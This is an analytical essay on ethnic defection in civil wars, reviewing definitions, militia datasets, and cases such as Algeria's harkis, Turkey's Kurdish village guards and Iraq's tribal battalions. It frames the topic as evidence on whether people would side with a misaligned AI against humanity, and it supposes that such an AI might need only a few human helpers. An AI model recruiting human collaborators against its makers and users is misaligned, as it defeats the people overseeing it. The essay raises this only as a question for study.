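# Ethnic defection in civil wars, and whether shared humanity would stop people from siding with an AI

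## What is ethnic defection?

When Kurdish separatists in northern Iraq fought the Ba'th government, the government armed other Kurds and sent them to fight the separatists. Voller's *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection* studies this policy using the files of the ruling party and the secret police.

Political scientists call what those Kurds did ethnic defection. Voller takes his definition from Kalyvas's *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (2008), the pioneering work on the subject. It defines ethnic defectors as people who join organisations "explicitly opposed to the national aspirations of the ethnic group" they regard as their own and "end up fighting" their coethnics (other members of that group).

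Ethnic defection also bears on whether people would knowingly help a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. If people often side against their own ethnic group, even in wartime and despite the strength of ethnic ties, they may also side with an AI against humanity.

### The definition, part by part

In Kalyvas's sense, an ethnic defector is someone who joins an army, police force or militia that openly opposes what their own ethnic group's nationalists want, whether that is an independent state or some form of self-rule. Complaining about the rebels or hoping they lose is not enough.

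A defector need not have been a rebel beforehand. By Kalyvas's definition, a Kurdish villager who had never carried a gun for the separatists but accepted one from Baghdad was as much a defector as a separatist commander who changed sides with all his men. Other scholars use a narrower concept. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, writes about ethnic insurgents who go over to the state, which excludes the villager because he was never an insurgent. A count of defectors will therefore be higher under Kalyvas's definition than under Staniland's.

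Defectors also continue to identify with their ethnic group. Voller says explicitly that people who join the government's side do not swap one ethnic identity for another. Kalyvas had made a similar point in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), but he added that defectors alter the identity they keep. Some describe themselves as "moderate" or "loyal" members of the group, while others shift to a different dimension of identity, such as tribe or religion. The later definition fits this second group somewhat less well, because someone who now thinks of himself as a tribesman first, and hardly at all as a Kurd, is a doubtful case of a Kurd fighting Kurds. An outsider also cannot easily check how he thinks of himself.

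Finally, the defector fights members of his own group. Kalyvas's phrase "end up fighting" can include people who drift into it. A man might sign on to guard a road near his village and, some months later, be searching his neighbours' houses.

The definition covers defectors whatever their motive, which may be revenge, safety or a belief that the rebels are ruining their people. Voller concedes that the word "defector" groups very different fighters together and can sound like a moral judgement, since many of these men would say they were serving their own kin. He keeps the word because it describes how governments saw them.

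The phrase "the national aspirations of the ethnic group" is also a problem because it presupposes that the group has a single set of aspirations and that somebody can say what they are. In practice, the rebels usually claim to speak for the group. The assumption of shared aspirations is slightly awkward for Kalyvas, whose main complaint about earlier research was that it treated each ethnic group as having one will. The safest reading is that the defector opposes the aims that the leading nationalist organisations announce in the group's name.

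### What does not count

A rebel who slips away and goes home has deserted, but he has not defected in Kalyvas's sense because he has not joined the enemy. Governments sometimes offer benefits to rebels who quit the war, typically in exchange for information. A rebel who accepts and then stays out of the fighting has not defected either.

Informing is harder to distinguish from defection because it can harm the rebels as much. An informer gives names or hiding places to the other side but does not join an armed organisation or fight. Kalyvas cites an estimate that the French resistance suffered more losses from betrayal in its own ranks than from German action between 1942 and 1944. A count of coethnics under arms for the government leaves out informers, so it understates how many people help the enemy.

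Some people try to satisfy both sides. Kalyvas quotes an American account of Hiep Hoa, a village in Vietnam, where a rice farmer might play the outraged peasant at a communist rally at midnight, then send his children to the government's school and vote in the government's election the next morning. The Vietcong could report that 90 percent of the villagers supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, even though the farmer had joined neither side. (That war was not an ethnic one, but the predicament is the same.) Kalyvas concludes from such cases that what people do in a civil war is poor evidence of what they want, and that the war itself widens the gap between the two. Likewise, a defector's decision to enlist with the government doesn't show whether he likes it.

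Defection differs from assimilation in that a defector still identifies with the ethnic group he fights against. Suppose a Kurd moves to Baghdad, raises his children in Arabic and eventually comes to see himself as an Arab. If he later fights Kurdish separatists, he is not a defector under Kalyvas's definition, because he no longer identifies as a Kurd.

Rebel movements also split into factions that often fight one another. A fighter who kills coethnics from a rival faction has not defected as long as both factions keep fighting the state, because he has not joined an organisation that opposes the national cause. He defects only if his faction allies with the state. However, Staniland identifies deadly rivalry between rebel factions as an important cause of defection.

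Scholars in this field use the word "ethnic" loosely. They generally treat an identity as ethnic if people acquire it by birth and an armed movement claims to speak for everyone who has it. Staniland, for example, built his theory on Sunni Arabs in Iraq who turned against the insurgency, though Sunni and Shi'a Arabs are divided by religion.

### Civil war without front lines

Ethnic defection happens in civil wars, mostly those of a particular type. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, counts an armed conflict as a civil war if it has caused more than a thousand deaths inside the borders of a recognised state and challenged that state's sovereignty. The state must be one of the main combatants, and the rebels must be capable of organised opposition. He also requires that the parties face the prospect of living together in one political unit afterwards, which separates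 civil wars from wars between countries.

Scholars call the rebels insurgents and the government they fight the incumbent. An occupying army can also be the incumbent, and Kalyvas takes many of his examples from the German occupation of the Soviet Union.

Most of these wars are irregular, meaning they have no front lines. A map of who controls what looks like a patchwork, and the more detailed the map, the messier it gets. Kalyvas sorts the patches by territorial control, the degree to which one armed side can keep its rival out of a place and punish or protect the people who live there. The incumbent controls places where government troops and officials can move about safely day and night. Insurgents control places where they can keep those troops and officials out day and night, so that the state can neither collect taxes nor draft young men. Places between these extremes are contested.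 In parts of the occupied Soviet Union, for example, a German garrison held a district in name while partisans came in after dark to raid and take reprisals. Either side could punish residents for helping the other.

Insurgents survive in irregular wars by hiding among civilians. Kalyvas calls the difficulty of telling them apart the identification problem, and an army with every material advantage can lose because of it. He cites a CIA estimate that less than 1 percent of the nearly two million small-unit operations carried out by American and allied forces in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 resulted in any contact with the insurgents. Insurgents face a similar problem, since they cannot be sure which of the villagers who feed them are also talking to the police.

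Local recruits are valuable to an incumbent government because they know the paths and the families and can often tell a guerrilla from a farmer, which helps the army find rebels and avoid killing bystanders. The government also gains politically, because having members of the rebels' ethnic group in its ranks lets it tell the rest of the group that supporting it is not treason.

The incumbent often puts such recruits into a pro-government militia, an armed group that fights for it outside the regular army and police. Voller cites the political scientists Sabine Carey, Neil Mitchell and Will Lowe, who found that incumbents in 61 countries relied on militias alongside their regular forces between 1982 and 2007. A government can also raise militias from its own ethnic base, so this figure doesn't measure ethnic defection. Voller calls a militia that the incumbent recruits from the community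 the rebels claim to represent a "defector militia". One example is the Sons of Iraq, a mostly Sunni force that the American-led coalition and the Iraqi government relied on to fight al-Qaeda's insurgents.

### The case for fixed loyalties

Kalyvas was arguing against a body of earlier research, much of it in international relations, that treated each ethnic group as a single actor. On this view, people's ethnic identities are formed before the war, become politically decisive as soon as the fighting starts, stay fixed while it lasts, and can be used to predict which side any individual will support. If this were right, defector militias should hardly exist. Brubaker (2004), in *Ethnicity without Groups*, criticised the same habit as "groupism". He observed that even scholars who believe people construct ethnic identities rather than simply inherit them slide back into writing about the struggles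 "of" ethnic groups.

Chaim Kaufmann gave reasons for the assumption in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996). He based his case mainly on what happens to people once the killing has begun, not on ancient hatreds. He thought one could work out how ethnic wars end without first settling what causes them.

Kaufmann's argument starts with the claim that war hardens ethnic identities. Leaders use nationalist rhetoric and stories of atrocities to mobilise their followers, and real atrocities make the stories more persuasive. Appeals across the ethnic line then persuade few people. This is one way Kaufmann distinguished ethnic wars from ideological ones, in which a party can hope to win people over with a better programme.

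Kaufmann also argued that people in an ethnic war can easily tell who belongs to which group, and that they will treat any member of the other group as hostile, whatever that person believes. A man who wants to stay out of the war or change sides is therefore little safer for his opinions. His own group is the only one likely to protect him, so he supports it.

The last step is the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. When one community arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that the weapons are only for defence, so they arm too, and every community becomes less safe. Kaufmann thought the dilemma was worst where the two populations lived intermixed. He wrote that power-sharing and campaigns to build a common identity would fail because they "do nothing to dampen the security dilemma". In his view, the only stable remedy was to separate the groups into areas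 that each could defend. Two years later, *When All Else Fails* (Kaufmann 1998) recommended separation only for the most extreme cases, as the lesser of two evils.

Sambanis called this reasoning "a series of unsubstantiated assertions" and tested the remedy on a new data set of civil wars since 1944. He found that partition did not help prevent a return to ethnic war. This is evidence against Kaufmann's policy, but it is little evidence against his premise about loyalty. Even if nobody ever changed sides, partition could fail for other reasons, such as new minorities in the new states.

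In a footnote to his 2006 book, Kalyvas listed Kaufmann among the writers who thought defection impossible in ethnic conflicts, and replied that in many such wars, though not all, armies systematically recruit from their ethnic rivals. Kalyvas could still accept that war hardens identity, because by his definition defectors continue to identify with their group. On this view, a person's identity does not determine what that person will do. A man could feel as strongly Kurdish as Kaufmann supposed and still enlist with Baghdad.

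Whether Kaufmann or Kalyvas is right depends largely on what the incumbent wants. Kaufmann's second step, in which the enemy treats every member of the group as a target, is convincing when the enemy means to kill or expel them all, because they then have no other side to join. Kalyvas pointed out that at least one side, usually the incumbent, more often wants to control the rival population than to exterminate or remove it, and an army with that aim has good reason to accept recruits from it. Kaufmann's article opens with a list of the ethnic wars of his day that includes Rwanda, where a genocide had taken place two years earlier, along with Chechnya, Kashmir and Sri Lanka. In the last three, governments were fighting to keep territory and the people in it, and researchers later studied cases of defection in all three. Staniland studied those in Kashmir and Sri Lanka, and *Defected and loyal*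 examines former Chechen insurgents who served in Moscow's paramilitaries.

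## How often do people fight against their own ethnic group's rebels?

Scholars wrote about defectors in Chechnya, Kashmir and Sri Lanka because defection happened there, so those wars can't show how common it is. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, describes defection from rebel organisations that make ethnic claims as "both possible and more common than widely thought". But some people, like Kaufmann, expected almost none, so defection could be more common than expected and still be unusual. Measuring the rate requires listing militias or wars by fixed rules, including those without defectors, and counting how many had them.

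### Counting militias

In *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence*, Carey, Mitchell and Lowe (2013) compiled a list of pro-government militias that later researchers built on. For a group to qualify, news reports must identify it as pro-government or government-sponsored, and it must be armed, be outside the regular security forces, and have some organisation, such as a name or a leader. Carey and her colleagues applied these rules conservatively, excluding groups that merely share an enemy with the government or that the government tolerates. But a militia can qualify without ever having used violence, and machetes or clubs count as arms.

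They found 332 such militias active between 1981 and 2007, and 88 of the 178 countries they covered had at least one. News reports described fewer than a third of the militias as having an ethnic membership, though no other membership trait was more common. Even those militias may have recruited from the government's own ethnic group.

In a chapter of *Ethno-Political Inequalities and Intra-State Conflict* (2018), Abbs, Govinda Clayton and Andrew Thomson re-examined 331 of these militias. They called a militia "ethnic" if it restricted membership to one or more politically relevant ethnic groups and its actions either supported such a group or targeted others for their ethnicity. By this test, 186 of the militias, or 56 percent, were ethnic.

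The share therefore rose from under a third to more than half, even though the list of militias was almost the same. Abbs and his co-authors added academic work and reports by non-governmental organisations to the news stories. They also inferred more, and in several appendix entries they write only that a militia "very likely" recruited from a given group. Figures for ethnic militias can vary this much depending on who codes the data.

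The three then looked up whether each militia's ethnic group held power, using a data set called Ethnic Power Relations, which records who controls the presidency, the cabinet and other senior posts. They called a militia "coethnic" if its group shared in power and a "defector" militia if its group was excluded. On average they counted 136 coethnic militias and 67 defector militias. These add up to more than 186 because a militia could change category when its group gained or lost office. An Uzbek militia in Afghanistan, for instance, counted as coethnic between 1993 and 1996, when Uzbeks had posts in the executive. Roughly one pro-government militia in five was a defector militia for at least part of the period.

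Two articles use "co-ethnic militia" in nearly opposite senses. In *The Ties That Bind*, Abbs, Clayton and Thomson (2020) use it for militias drawn from the ruling elite's own ethnic group. In *Ethnicity and conflict severity*, Aliyev and Souleimanov (2019) use it for militias recruited from the rebels' ethnic group. The articles could therefore seem to contradict each other about militias when they are describing different groups.

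### Do the 67 militias measure defection?

Counts of defector militias only approximate how often people fight their own ethnic group's rebels, because a group can be excluded from power without being the group the rebels claim to fight for. Abbs says that defector militias most often shared the insurgents' ethnicity or operated where insurgents were active, but the appendix lists exceptions. One is a Kenyan militia that the Kisii people set up to deal with criminals. Another is the Lord's Resistance Army, a foreign force in Sudan that also recruited Sudanese Acholi.

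Southern Sudan is harder to classify. The appendix lists militias of the Murle, a small people hostile to the southern rebellion, and several factions of Nuer and Shilluk who left the main rebel army because Dinka dominated it. All of these men fought their own group if that group is "southerners", but many of them fought a different group if it is the Nuer or the Murle. The South Sudan Defence Forces, an umbrella body for such militias, sided with Khartoum for tactical reasons, even though Khartoum opposed southern independence and the militias favoured it. Kalyvas's definition fits this combination poorly.

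The total also depends on how many groups a movement splits into. Abbs lists 50 of the defector militias, from 13 countries, but 28 of them are from Indonesia or Sudan. The 14 Indonesian entries are 13 sub-groups and the umbrella organisation they belonged to, which wanted East Timor to stay Indonesian. Counting that organisation once would cut the list from 50 to 37. Turkey's Kurdish village guards, a force of tens of thousands, count as one entry, the same as each East Timorese sub-group.

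The number of countries is more reliable. Thirteen is about 15 percent of the 88 countries in which Carey and her colleagues found any militia, and it includes Iraq, Turkey, Sri Lanka, Russia, India and Sudan, where some of the period's longest ethnic wars took place. Other ethnic wars have no such militia on the list. The seven militias that Abbs lists for the Philippines are all Christian, and most of them formed to fight Muslim separatists. The seven for Yugoslavia are all Serb. Kaufmann had wars like those in Yugoslavia in mind, and the list largely matches what he predicted for them.

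The best denominator would be the number of wars in which rebels claimed to fight for an ethnic group. Aliyev and Souleimanov come closest to this. They examined 84 conflicts with pro-government militias between 1989 and 2014 and classed 58 as ethnic, but they do not report in how many of the 58 the government recruited from the rebels' side. Because they included only wars with militias, even that share would overstate the rate for ethnic wars in general. The overstatement may be small, since they cite an estimate that militias took part in more than 80 percent of wars within states.

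They report that the two kinds of militia, those recruited from the rebels' group and all others, appeared in the same conflict in fewer than 8 percent of cases. This seems to conflict with Abbs's finding that defector militias rarely operate in countries where the ruling group has no militia of its own (the exceptions were Mexico and Myanmar). Part of the reason is probably that the first figure is counted by conflict and Abbs's by country. A government can arm its own people in one province and the rebels' kin in another, so that both kinds of militia exist in the country but not in the same war. The differing definitions must also account for some of the gap.

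So there is no reliable percentage for ethnic wars, but defection is too common to dismiss as an oddity. The evidence indicates that over a 27-year period, governments in at least a dozen countries raised militias from excluded groups, usually from the people the rebels claimed to represent.

### From militias to people

None of this shows how likely any one person is to defect. Abbs counts 67 defector militias but also writes that mass defection is very rare. Algeria shows how both can be true.

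Between 1954 and 1962 the National Liberation Front (FLN) fought to end French rule in Algeria. Tens of thousands of Algerian Muslims served the French army as auxiliaries called harkis. Strictly, harkis were the men of certain mobile units, but people often use the name for every Algerian who fought for France. Aliyev and Souleimanov, following Kalyvas, cite 1950s Algeria as a place where local recruits supplied intelligence that regular troops were less able to get.

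The table compares an assumed peak of 60,000 harkis under arms with three other numbers. All the figures are rounded and give only a sense of scale.

| Compared with | Round figure | 60,000 harkis as a share |
|---|---|---|
| FLN fighters | 30,000 | 200 percent |
| Adult Algerian Muslim men | 2 million | 3 percent |
| All Algerian Muslims | 9 million | 0.7 percent |

On these figures, twice as many Algerians were fighting for France as against it, but 97 in every 100 Algerian men had not become harkis. Both France and the FLN could have cited the figures in their favour.

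The FLN's fighters made up only 1.5 percent of adult men, and about 95 percent of men fought for neither side. We can't assume these men were loyal to either the rebellion or France just because they stayed at home. Among Algerians who did take up arms, siding with France was common.

The number of FLN fighters is the least certain of these figures, because it depends on whether one includes part-time helpers and the units waiting across the border in Tunisia and Morocco. If there were half as many harkis and twice as many FLN fighters, the harkis would go from outnumbering the FLN two to one to being outnumbered two to one, but their share of adult men would only fall from 3 percent to 1.5. The claim that few individuals defected is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the data than any claim about which side had more Algerians.

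The table describes a single moment, but men joined and left throughout the war. If the army had kept 60,000 harkis at any one time for six years, and each had served for two years, 180,000 men would have been harkis at some point, or 9 percent of adult men. Including Algerians in the regular French army would raise the figure further. Comparing everyone who ever served France with the rebels' strength on a particular day would make defection look several times more common than it was.

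The share of wars with defection can also be much higher than the share of people who defect. If ten ethnic wars each involve a group of a million people, and the government recruits 5,000 members of the group in eight of those wars, defection occurs in 80 percent of the wars but involves 0.4 percent of the people. Saying that "defection is common" would be accurate about the wars but misleading about how many people defect.

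Which rate matters depends on how many recruits the enemy needs. An army that needs only some guides and interrogators who speak the language can find enough of them even in a group where nearly everyone refuses. Likewise, if a misaligned AI needed only a few human helpers, most people's refusal would be little comfort.

### The village guards and the choice of denominator

Turkey began recruiting Kurdish village guards in the 1980s to fight the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Aliyev and Souleimanov cite them as a typical case of a militia drawn from the rebels' own ethnic group. The share of Kurds who became guards is hard to calculate, even with an exact count of the guards, because there is no agreed figure for Turkey's Kurdish population. A force of 50,000 would be one person in 240 if there were 12 million Kurds and one in 360 if there were 18 million.

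The national share also obscures local differences, because the state recruited unevenly. It wanted guards in the south-eastern villages where the PKK operated, not among Kurds in Istanbul. In a village where twenty of the sixty grown men joined, residents would see one man in three serving as a guard.

The guards also show why the number of defectors may not fall when the fighting does. Abbs, citing earlier research, reports that many guards worked against efforts to end the conflict because others had branded them traitors, and they feared reprisals and a lower social standing once it was over. That fear became more immediate in May 2025, when the PKK announced that it would dissolve itself. The guards are on the Turkish state's payroll and only the state can disband them, so a count taken now would include men whose original enemy has announced its own end.

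### What distorts the counts

Carey and colleagues expected their list to be too short because it relies on news reports, which are most likely to miss small local militias. Carey, Mitchell and Paula (2022) raised the total to 504 for 1981 to 2014 in *The life, death and diversity of pro-government militias*. The new total covers seven more years, which probably explains part of the increase. The database's website, *The Pro-Government Militias Database (PGMD)*, links each militia to the main documents behind its entry, so readers can check doubtful cases.

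The coding rules also exclude many defectors. Coethnics in the regular army or police do not count, and a militia leaves the database once the government absorbs it into those forces. The East Timorese militias drop out in December 1999, when a transitional administration took over the territory, although some were still active. The database starts in 1981, so it omits the colonial wars, including those in Algeria and in Kenya, where Kikuyu loyalists fought Kikuyu rebels for the British.

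Other errors make defection look more common than it was. Carey counts a militia if it is equipped for violence, while Kalyvas counts people as defectors only if they end up fighting. Voller notes that irregulars sometimes volunteer just to get weapons. A farmer who takes a rifle to protect his sheep and never leaves the village is on the government's roll, but it is a stretch to say that he has turned on his people.

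A government's own figure for its defectors is partly propaganda. Some of the listed recruits may not exist, because a commander who is paid for each recruit gains by inventing a few. His superiors may not check carefully, since the government also wants the number to be high. Voller quotes a warning from Carey and Mitchell that governments may be tempted to create "artificial bottom-up groups".

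Coercion is harder to account for because it distorts the count in both directions. Turkish forces emptied many Kurdish villages during the 1990s, and villages that refused to provide guards were at particular risk. A man who enlisted under that threat counts as a defector because he fought for the state, but his enlistment is poor evidence that Kurds were willing to fight other Kurds. According to Abbs, insurgents also often retaliate against their own ethnic kin to deter and punish defection. Some men who wanted to change sides therefore never did, and no count includes them. Without knowing which side frightened people more, we cannot tell whether the number who defected is higher or lower than the number who wanted to.

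The hardest error to correct is the omission of failed recruitment attempts. If a government tried to recruit from the rebels' group and hardly anyone came, there may have been no militia for journalists to report or scholars to study. Abbs's appendix includes one such failure, the Village Leagues, described there as an unsuccessful attempt by Israel to create a lasting Palestinian militia on its side. No one knows how many other failures went unrecorded, and counting them would lower the rate at which governments succeed.

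Israel's more recent attempt in Gaza, by contrast, has drawn few recruits and a great deal of coverage. In June 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that Israel was backing clans in Gaza that opposed Hamas. The best known of the armed groups, the Popular Forces, operated around Rafah under Yasser Abu Shabab, who died in December 2025. If the group had 300 men in a population of about two million, it had recruited fewer than two people in 10,000, a far smaller share than the harkis made up in Algeria.

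Whether the Popular Forces belong in the data is debatable. Carey and her colleagues listed only groups active within their own government's borders, and Gaza's status makes that rule hard to apply, although Abbs listed the Village Leagues under Israel. Under Kalyvas's definition, the men are ethnic defectors if they fight other Palestinians alongside a state that opposes Palestinian national aims. They would no doubt answer, as people in their position usually do, that Hamas is not the Palestinian nation.

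## What makes people cross ethnic lines?

France recruited tens of thousands of Algerian Muslims, while the Popular Forces in Gaza drew few people. Ethnic feeling alone doesn't explain why a government's offer can attract many people in one place and almost nobody in another. In his 2008 article, Kalyvas argues that the best predictors of ethnic defection are how much territory each side controls and how much violence the insurgents have already used.

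### From control to recruitment

Villagers tend to cooperate with whichever side can protect and punish them, even if they started out wanting the other side to win. Kalyvas thinks an army's control of a place can produce local support as well as result from it. An army gains control mostly by having enough troops and weapons, and cooperation follows.

Rebel violence gives some people a motive to defect. Insurgents who hold a district usually kill some of the people they suspect of informing. The victims' relatives hold a grudge but can do little about it while the insurgents remain in charge. If the army then drives the insurgents out, the relatives have someone willing to arm them for the first time. Kalyvas calls revenge a strong incentive for defection. Asking people their opinions in the first week of the war could not have identified these recruits, because the grudge did not exist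 yet. He stresses that many people enter a war long after it starts, for reasons the war itself created.

A man who wants revenge still needs someone to recruit him. The government has to find candidates, check that they are not rebel agents, arm and pay them, and keep their families alive. Kalyvas argues that defection can come mainly from this demand for collaborators rather than from individuals changing their minds, and that only an organisation capable of such a complex operation can create the demand. A weak government could therefore control an area where many people want revenge and still fail to raise a militia.

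Researchers have tested the link between control and cooperation more than the other parts of this explanation. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, calls it the control-collaboration model and reviews tests of it. The model starts from the identification problem, which is that armed groups can't tell who is helping the enemy unless somebody informs them. Killing people for what they have done (selective violence) deters others from doing the same. If a group instead kills people for their ethnicity or address (indiscriminate violence), others who share that trait have a reason to seek protection from its rival, provided the rival can offer it.

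Selective violence depends on informers, and people inform only when they expect protection from retaliation. The model therefore predicts that a group will do little selective killing where it is weak, since nobody there dares to inform for it. It also predicts little where the group has complete control, because few people risk helping the other side. Selective killing should peak where a group is stronger but its rival can still get in.

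Kalyvas tested this prediction on the Greek Civil War, and he and others later used the Hamlet Evaluation System, data that the American military collected during the Vietnam War. Two findings from Vietnam fit the model. The Vietcong used selective violence much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they fully controlled, those that both sides contested, or those under the government. The government's side did its heaviest bombing and shelling in hamlets the Vietcong fully controlled, where it was least able to tell residents apart.

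Other results fit the model less well. Gonzalo Vargas studied Barrancabermeja, a Colombian city where right-wing paramilitaries took neighbourhoods from left-wing guerrillas, and found that the paramilitaries killed selectively in areas the guerrillas still nearly controlled. Under the model, they should have lacked the information to do this, but they got it mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides, and much less from residents. Defection can therefore extend a government's reach into places it does not yet hold, as well as result from that reach. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found something similar in the West Bank and Gaza, where Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attribute this to Israel's far greater power and to the split between Fatah and Hamas. In Vietnam, Rex Douglass found that the government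 got intelligence even from contested and rebel-held communities, perhaps because residents hoped that informing would spare them from random attack.

So a side with overwhelming resources can sometimes get help from people it cannot protect. These studies also count killings rather than recruits, and only the Israeli-Palestinian one concerns a clearly ethnic conflict. They make it more credible that control changes behaviour, but they are indirect evidence about whether people will take up arms against their own ethnic group.

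### A villager's choice

A change in control could change what a man does without changing what he believes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a villager mildly favours the rebels. He values helping them at 20 points and the shame of fighting for the government at minus 20. The government's militia offers pay worth 30 points to him, and the rebels pay nothing.

The man loses 100 points if either side punishes him, so a 10 percent chance of punishment means an expected loss of 10 points. If he works for one side, the other has a 70 percent chance of punishing him if it controls the village and a 10 percent chance if it has lost control. If he stays out of the war, his risk of punishment is 10 percent everywhere, because both sides suspect men who refuse to commit.

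| His choice | Rebels control the village | Government controls the village |
|---|---|---|
| Help the rebels | 20 − 10 = +10 | 20 − 70 = −50 |
| Stay out | −10 | −10 |
| Join the militia | 30 − 20 − 70 = −60 | 30 − 20 − 10 = 0 |

He helps the rebels while they hold the village and joins the militia once the government holds it, even though his sympathies count for the same 20 points in both columns.

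In this example, the government would have to pay him more than 100 points to make joining his best choice while the rebels hold the village. After the government takes the village, anything above 20 is enough. On these numbers, a government that offers money without protection will recruit few people.

Now suppose the rebels kill his brother, so that fighting them is worth 20 points to him and helping them is worth −20. In a government-held village, he would join the militia even without pay. If the rebels still held the village, joining would score −20 and keeping quiet −10, so despite his grudge he would not join until the army arrived.

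The result holds only if his sympathies are mild. If he gained 100 points from helping the rebels and lost 100 from betraying them, he would keep helping them even under government control. Kalyvas's explanation therefore works only if a fair number of people have loyalties that are real but not overriding.

It also needs a government that spares those who join it. If the government had a 70 percent chance of killing him whatever he did, joining the militia would come to −60 at best and helping the rebels to −50, so he would stay with the rebels even though he only mildly prefers them. In a war like that, the same arithmetic gives Kaufmann's prediction.

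Real villagers have to guess these odds, often by watching what their neighbours do, so one prominent family's choice can sway a whole village.

### Baghdad's tribal battalions

The villager in the example responds to a government's offer, but Kalyvas says relatively little about why governments make such offers. Voller studied the governments' side in two wars. For Iraq, he used files that coalition and Kurdish forces captured during the Ba'th government's defeats in 1991 and 2003. For southern Sudan's first civil war, from 1955 to 1972, he used police and military intelligence records that southern rebels saved when the army withdrew from most of its strongholds.

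Before the Ba'th Party took power in 1968, Iraqi governments hired Kurds to fight other Kurds when they needed them. They recruited these fighters, known as *fursan*, or knights, through tribal leaders. The Ba'th government gave the recruits uniforms and identity papers and eventually called their units National Defence Battalions. Tens of thousands of men served in them. Each battalion was commanded by a *mustashar*, literally an adviser, who was usually a notable of the tribe that supplied its men. An order of June 1986 set battalions at about 500 men and required every man to come from the commander's own tribe and governorate.

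Security officials in Erbil told their officers that recruits should be loyal to the *mustashar* "much more than their commitment to military laws and officers". This was an unusual way to build a military unit, because most armies try to weaken a soldier's other loyalties, and the Ba'th government itself tried to reduce the influence of tribes in state institutions.

The results were poor, and the Iraqi government knew it. Shortly before the Ba'th coup, Iraqi intelligence reported that *fursan* leaders had met Mulla Mustafa Barzani, the leader of the Kurdish rebellion, and plotted with him to kill government agents. In the 1980s officers reported that recruits were giving the rebels their rifles, or lending them identity cards to get through checkpoints. Militia service exempted men from the front in the war with Iran, so some commanders took bribes to enlist army deserters. Around Mosul,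 militiamen robbed Arab communities that supported the government.

They did not fight well either. In 1981 an intelligence officer in Diyala blamed a new squad's performance for a surge in rebel numbers, and another assessment that year found a squad unfit to fight the rebels. By 1984, according to an intelligence report, Battalion 38 took no part in offensives and only guarded its own tribal area. The army assigned many battalions to guard warehouses and sent the party's paramilitary force to monitor the battalions. Later they mostly raided villages suspected of sheltering rebels, which led to their part in the Anfal campaign against the Kurdish countryside.

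Baghdad nevertheless went on recruiting Kurdish militias until it lost the Kurdish provinces in 1991. Voller considers three possible reasons. He accepts that military need was part of the explanation, since militiamen guarding warehouses freed soldiers for the Iranian front. The militias do not seem to have been too strong to disband, because in 1970 the government, then relatively weak, broke up a unit near Mosul whose leader was close to the rebels. The battalions might also have been a way to bribe tribal chiefs, but a government can do that more safely without handing out thousands of rifles, for example by ignoring the chiefs' smuggling.

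He concludes that Baghdad also wanted the battalions in order to divide the Kurds. On this view the government formed units to encourage defection, not only to give existing defectors somewhere to serve. The best evidence is what officials wrote when they proposed or approved the units. One senior intelligence officer who wanted a squad in the Khalifan district of Erbil argued that, even if its men fought badly, it would at least start clashes between their tribe and another that sided with the rebels. In January 1987 officials made one chief's appointment as *mustashar* depend on his ability to keep in touch with rebels over whom he had tribal influence.

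Local intelligence offices kept careful records of tribal feuds, which told them where such an offer might work. In a 2003 article on action and identity in civil wars, Kalyvas argued that what people do in a war often follows local and private quarrels and has little to do with the issue that supposedly divides the two sides. A tribesman who took a rifle from the government to fight a neighboring tribe might have given no thought to Kurdish autonomy. The government did not need him to care about it, as long as the neighboring tribe supported the rebels.

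Iraqi officials recorded the ethnicity and religious community of every militiaman, but not of men joining the regular security forces. These categories were flexible. The government often registered Yazidis, a Kurdish-speaking religious minority, as Arabs, which made them liable for army service and ineligible for the battalions. After many resisted conscription, officials allowed some of them into the battalions, registered those men as Kurds, and often put them in all-Yazidi units.

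Militia service also tied recruits to the government in a way that informing did not, because their neighbours could see them serving. When Baghdad signed a peace agreement with Barzani's party in 1970, Kurdish nationalists burned the property of men who had fought for the government and drove them out of their villages. The next year a group of chiefs wrote to Baghdad that years of loyalty had made them enemies of Barzani, and that they now thought it had been a mistake. They still asked Baghdad for help because they had nobody else to ask. Recruitment had provoked rebel violence, which made the recruits more dependent on the government and gave their families new reasons for revenge.

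### Southern Sudan and the limits of two cases

In 1962 Khartoum's officials were still trying to stop the Toposa, a people of south-eastern Sudan, from getting weapons from Ethiopia, because they feared the Toposa would use them in tribal feuds. Two years later the provincial authorities decided to arm loyal chiefs, including the Toposa's. They chose the Toposa because their Dinka and Boya neighbours, with whom they had long fought over cattle, seemed to favour the rebels in the civil war. Police had kept a checkpoint to control the Toposa's movements but removed it in 1965, when Toposa raids on those neighbours became routine.

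Like the Iraqi army, the Sudanese army had little trust in its militias. In 1968 it refused to let militiamen take over soldiers' duties in the district of Maridi. As prime minister in 1966, Sadiq al-Mahdi promised to abolish the militias but never did. Police officers had recommended a single headquarters for them, which would have made military sense, but the government refused, so the militias' leaders never formed a common front. The chairman of Maridi's security committee explained the militias' purpose most clearly. He told a meeting in August 1965 that the rebels had believed only northerners were their enemies, and now they saw people of their own race fighting them.

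Voller makes a strong case that officials in both countries thought this way, but two cases can't settle whether the militias actually produced defection. He chose wars in which militias and defection were both common. Measuring the militias' effect would also require looking at wars or districts where the government raised no militias among the rebels' people, to see how many defected anyway. He acknowledges that a detailed study of two wars can't rule out other causes the way a comparison of many wars might.

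The files are also much better evidence of intentions than of effects. Officials recorded what they hoped a militia would do, and an officer responsible for a useless unit had good reason to claim that it served some subtler purpose. Voller concedes that the Sudanese records do not directly connect recruitment with loyalty to Khartoum, and that both governments may have discovered the political advantages only after years of using militias. If so, the wish to divide the rebels' people explains why the militias lasted, but the governments may have created them for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of soldiers.

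### Fikret Abdić's breakaway region

During the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995, the mostly Muslim government in Sarajevo, led by Alija Izetbegović, fought Serb forces that wanted to break up the country. In September 1993 Fikret Abdić, a Muslim politician and businessman, declared an autonomous province around his home town of Velika Kladuša, in north-western Bosnia, and went to war with the government's army. No government planned this split among Muslims. Kalyvas and Sambanis (2016) note in *Bosnia's Civil War* that Serbs from the neighbouring Krajina region of Croatia supported these anti-government Muslims.

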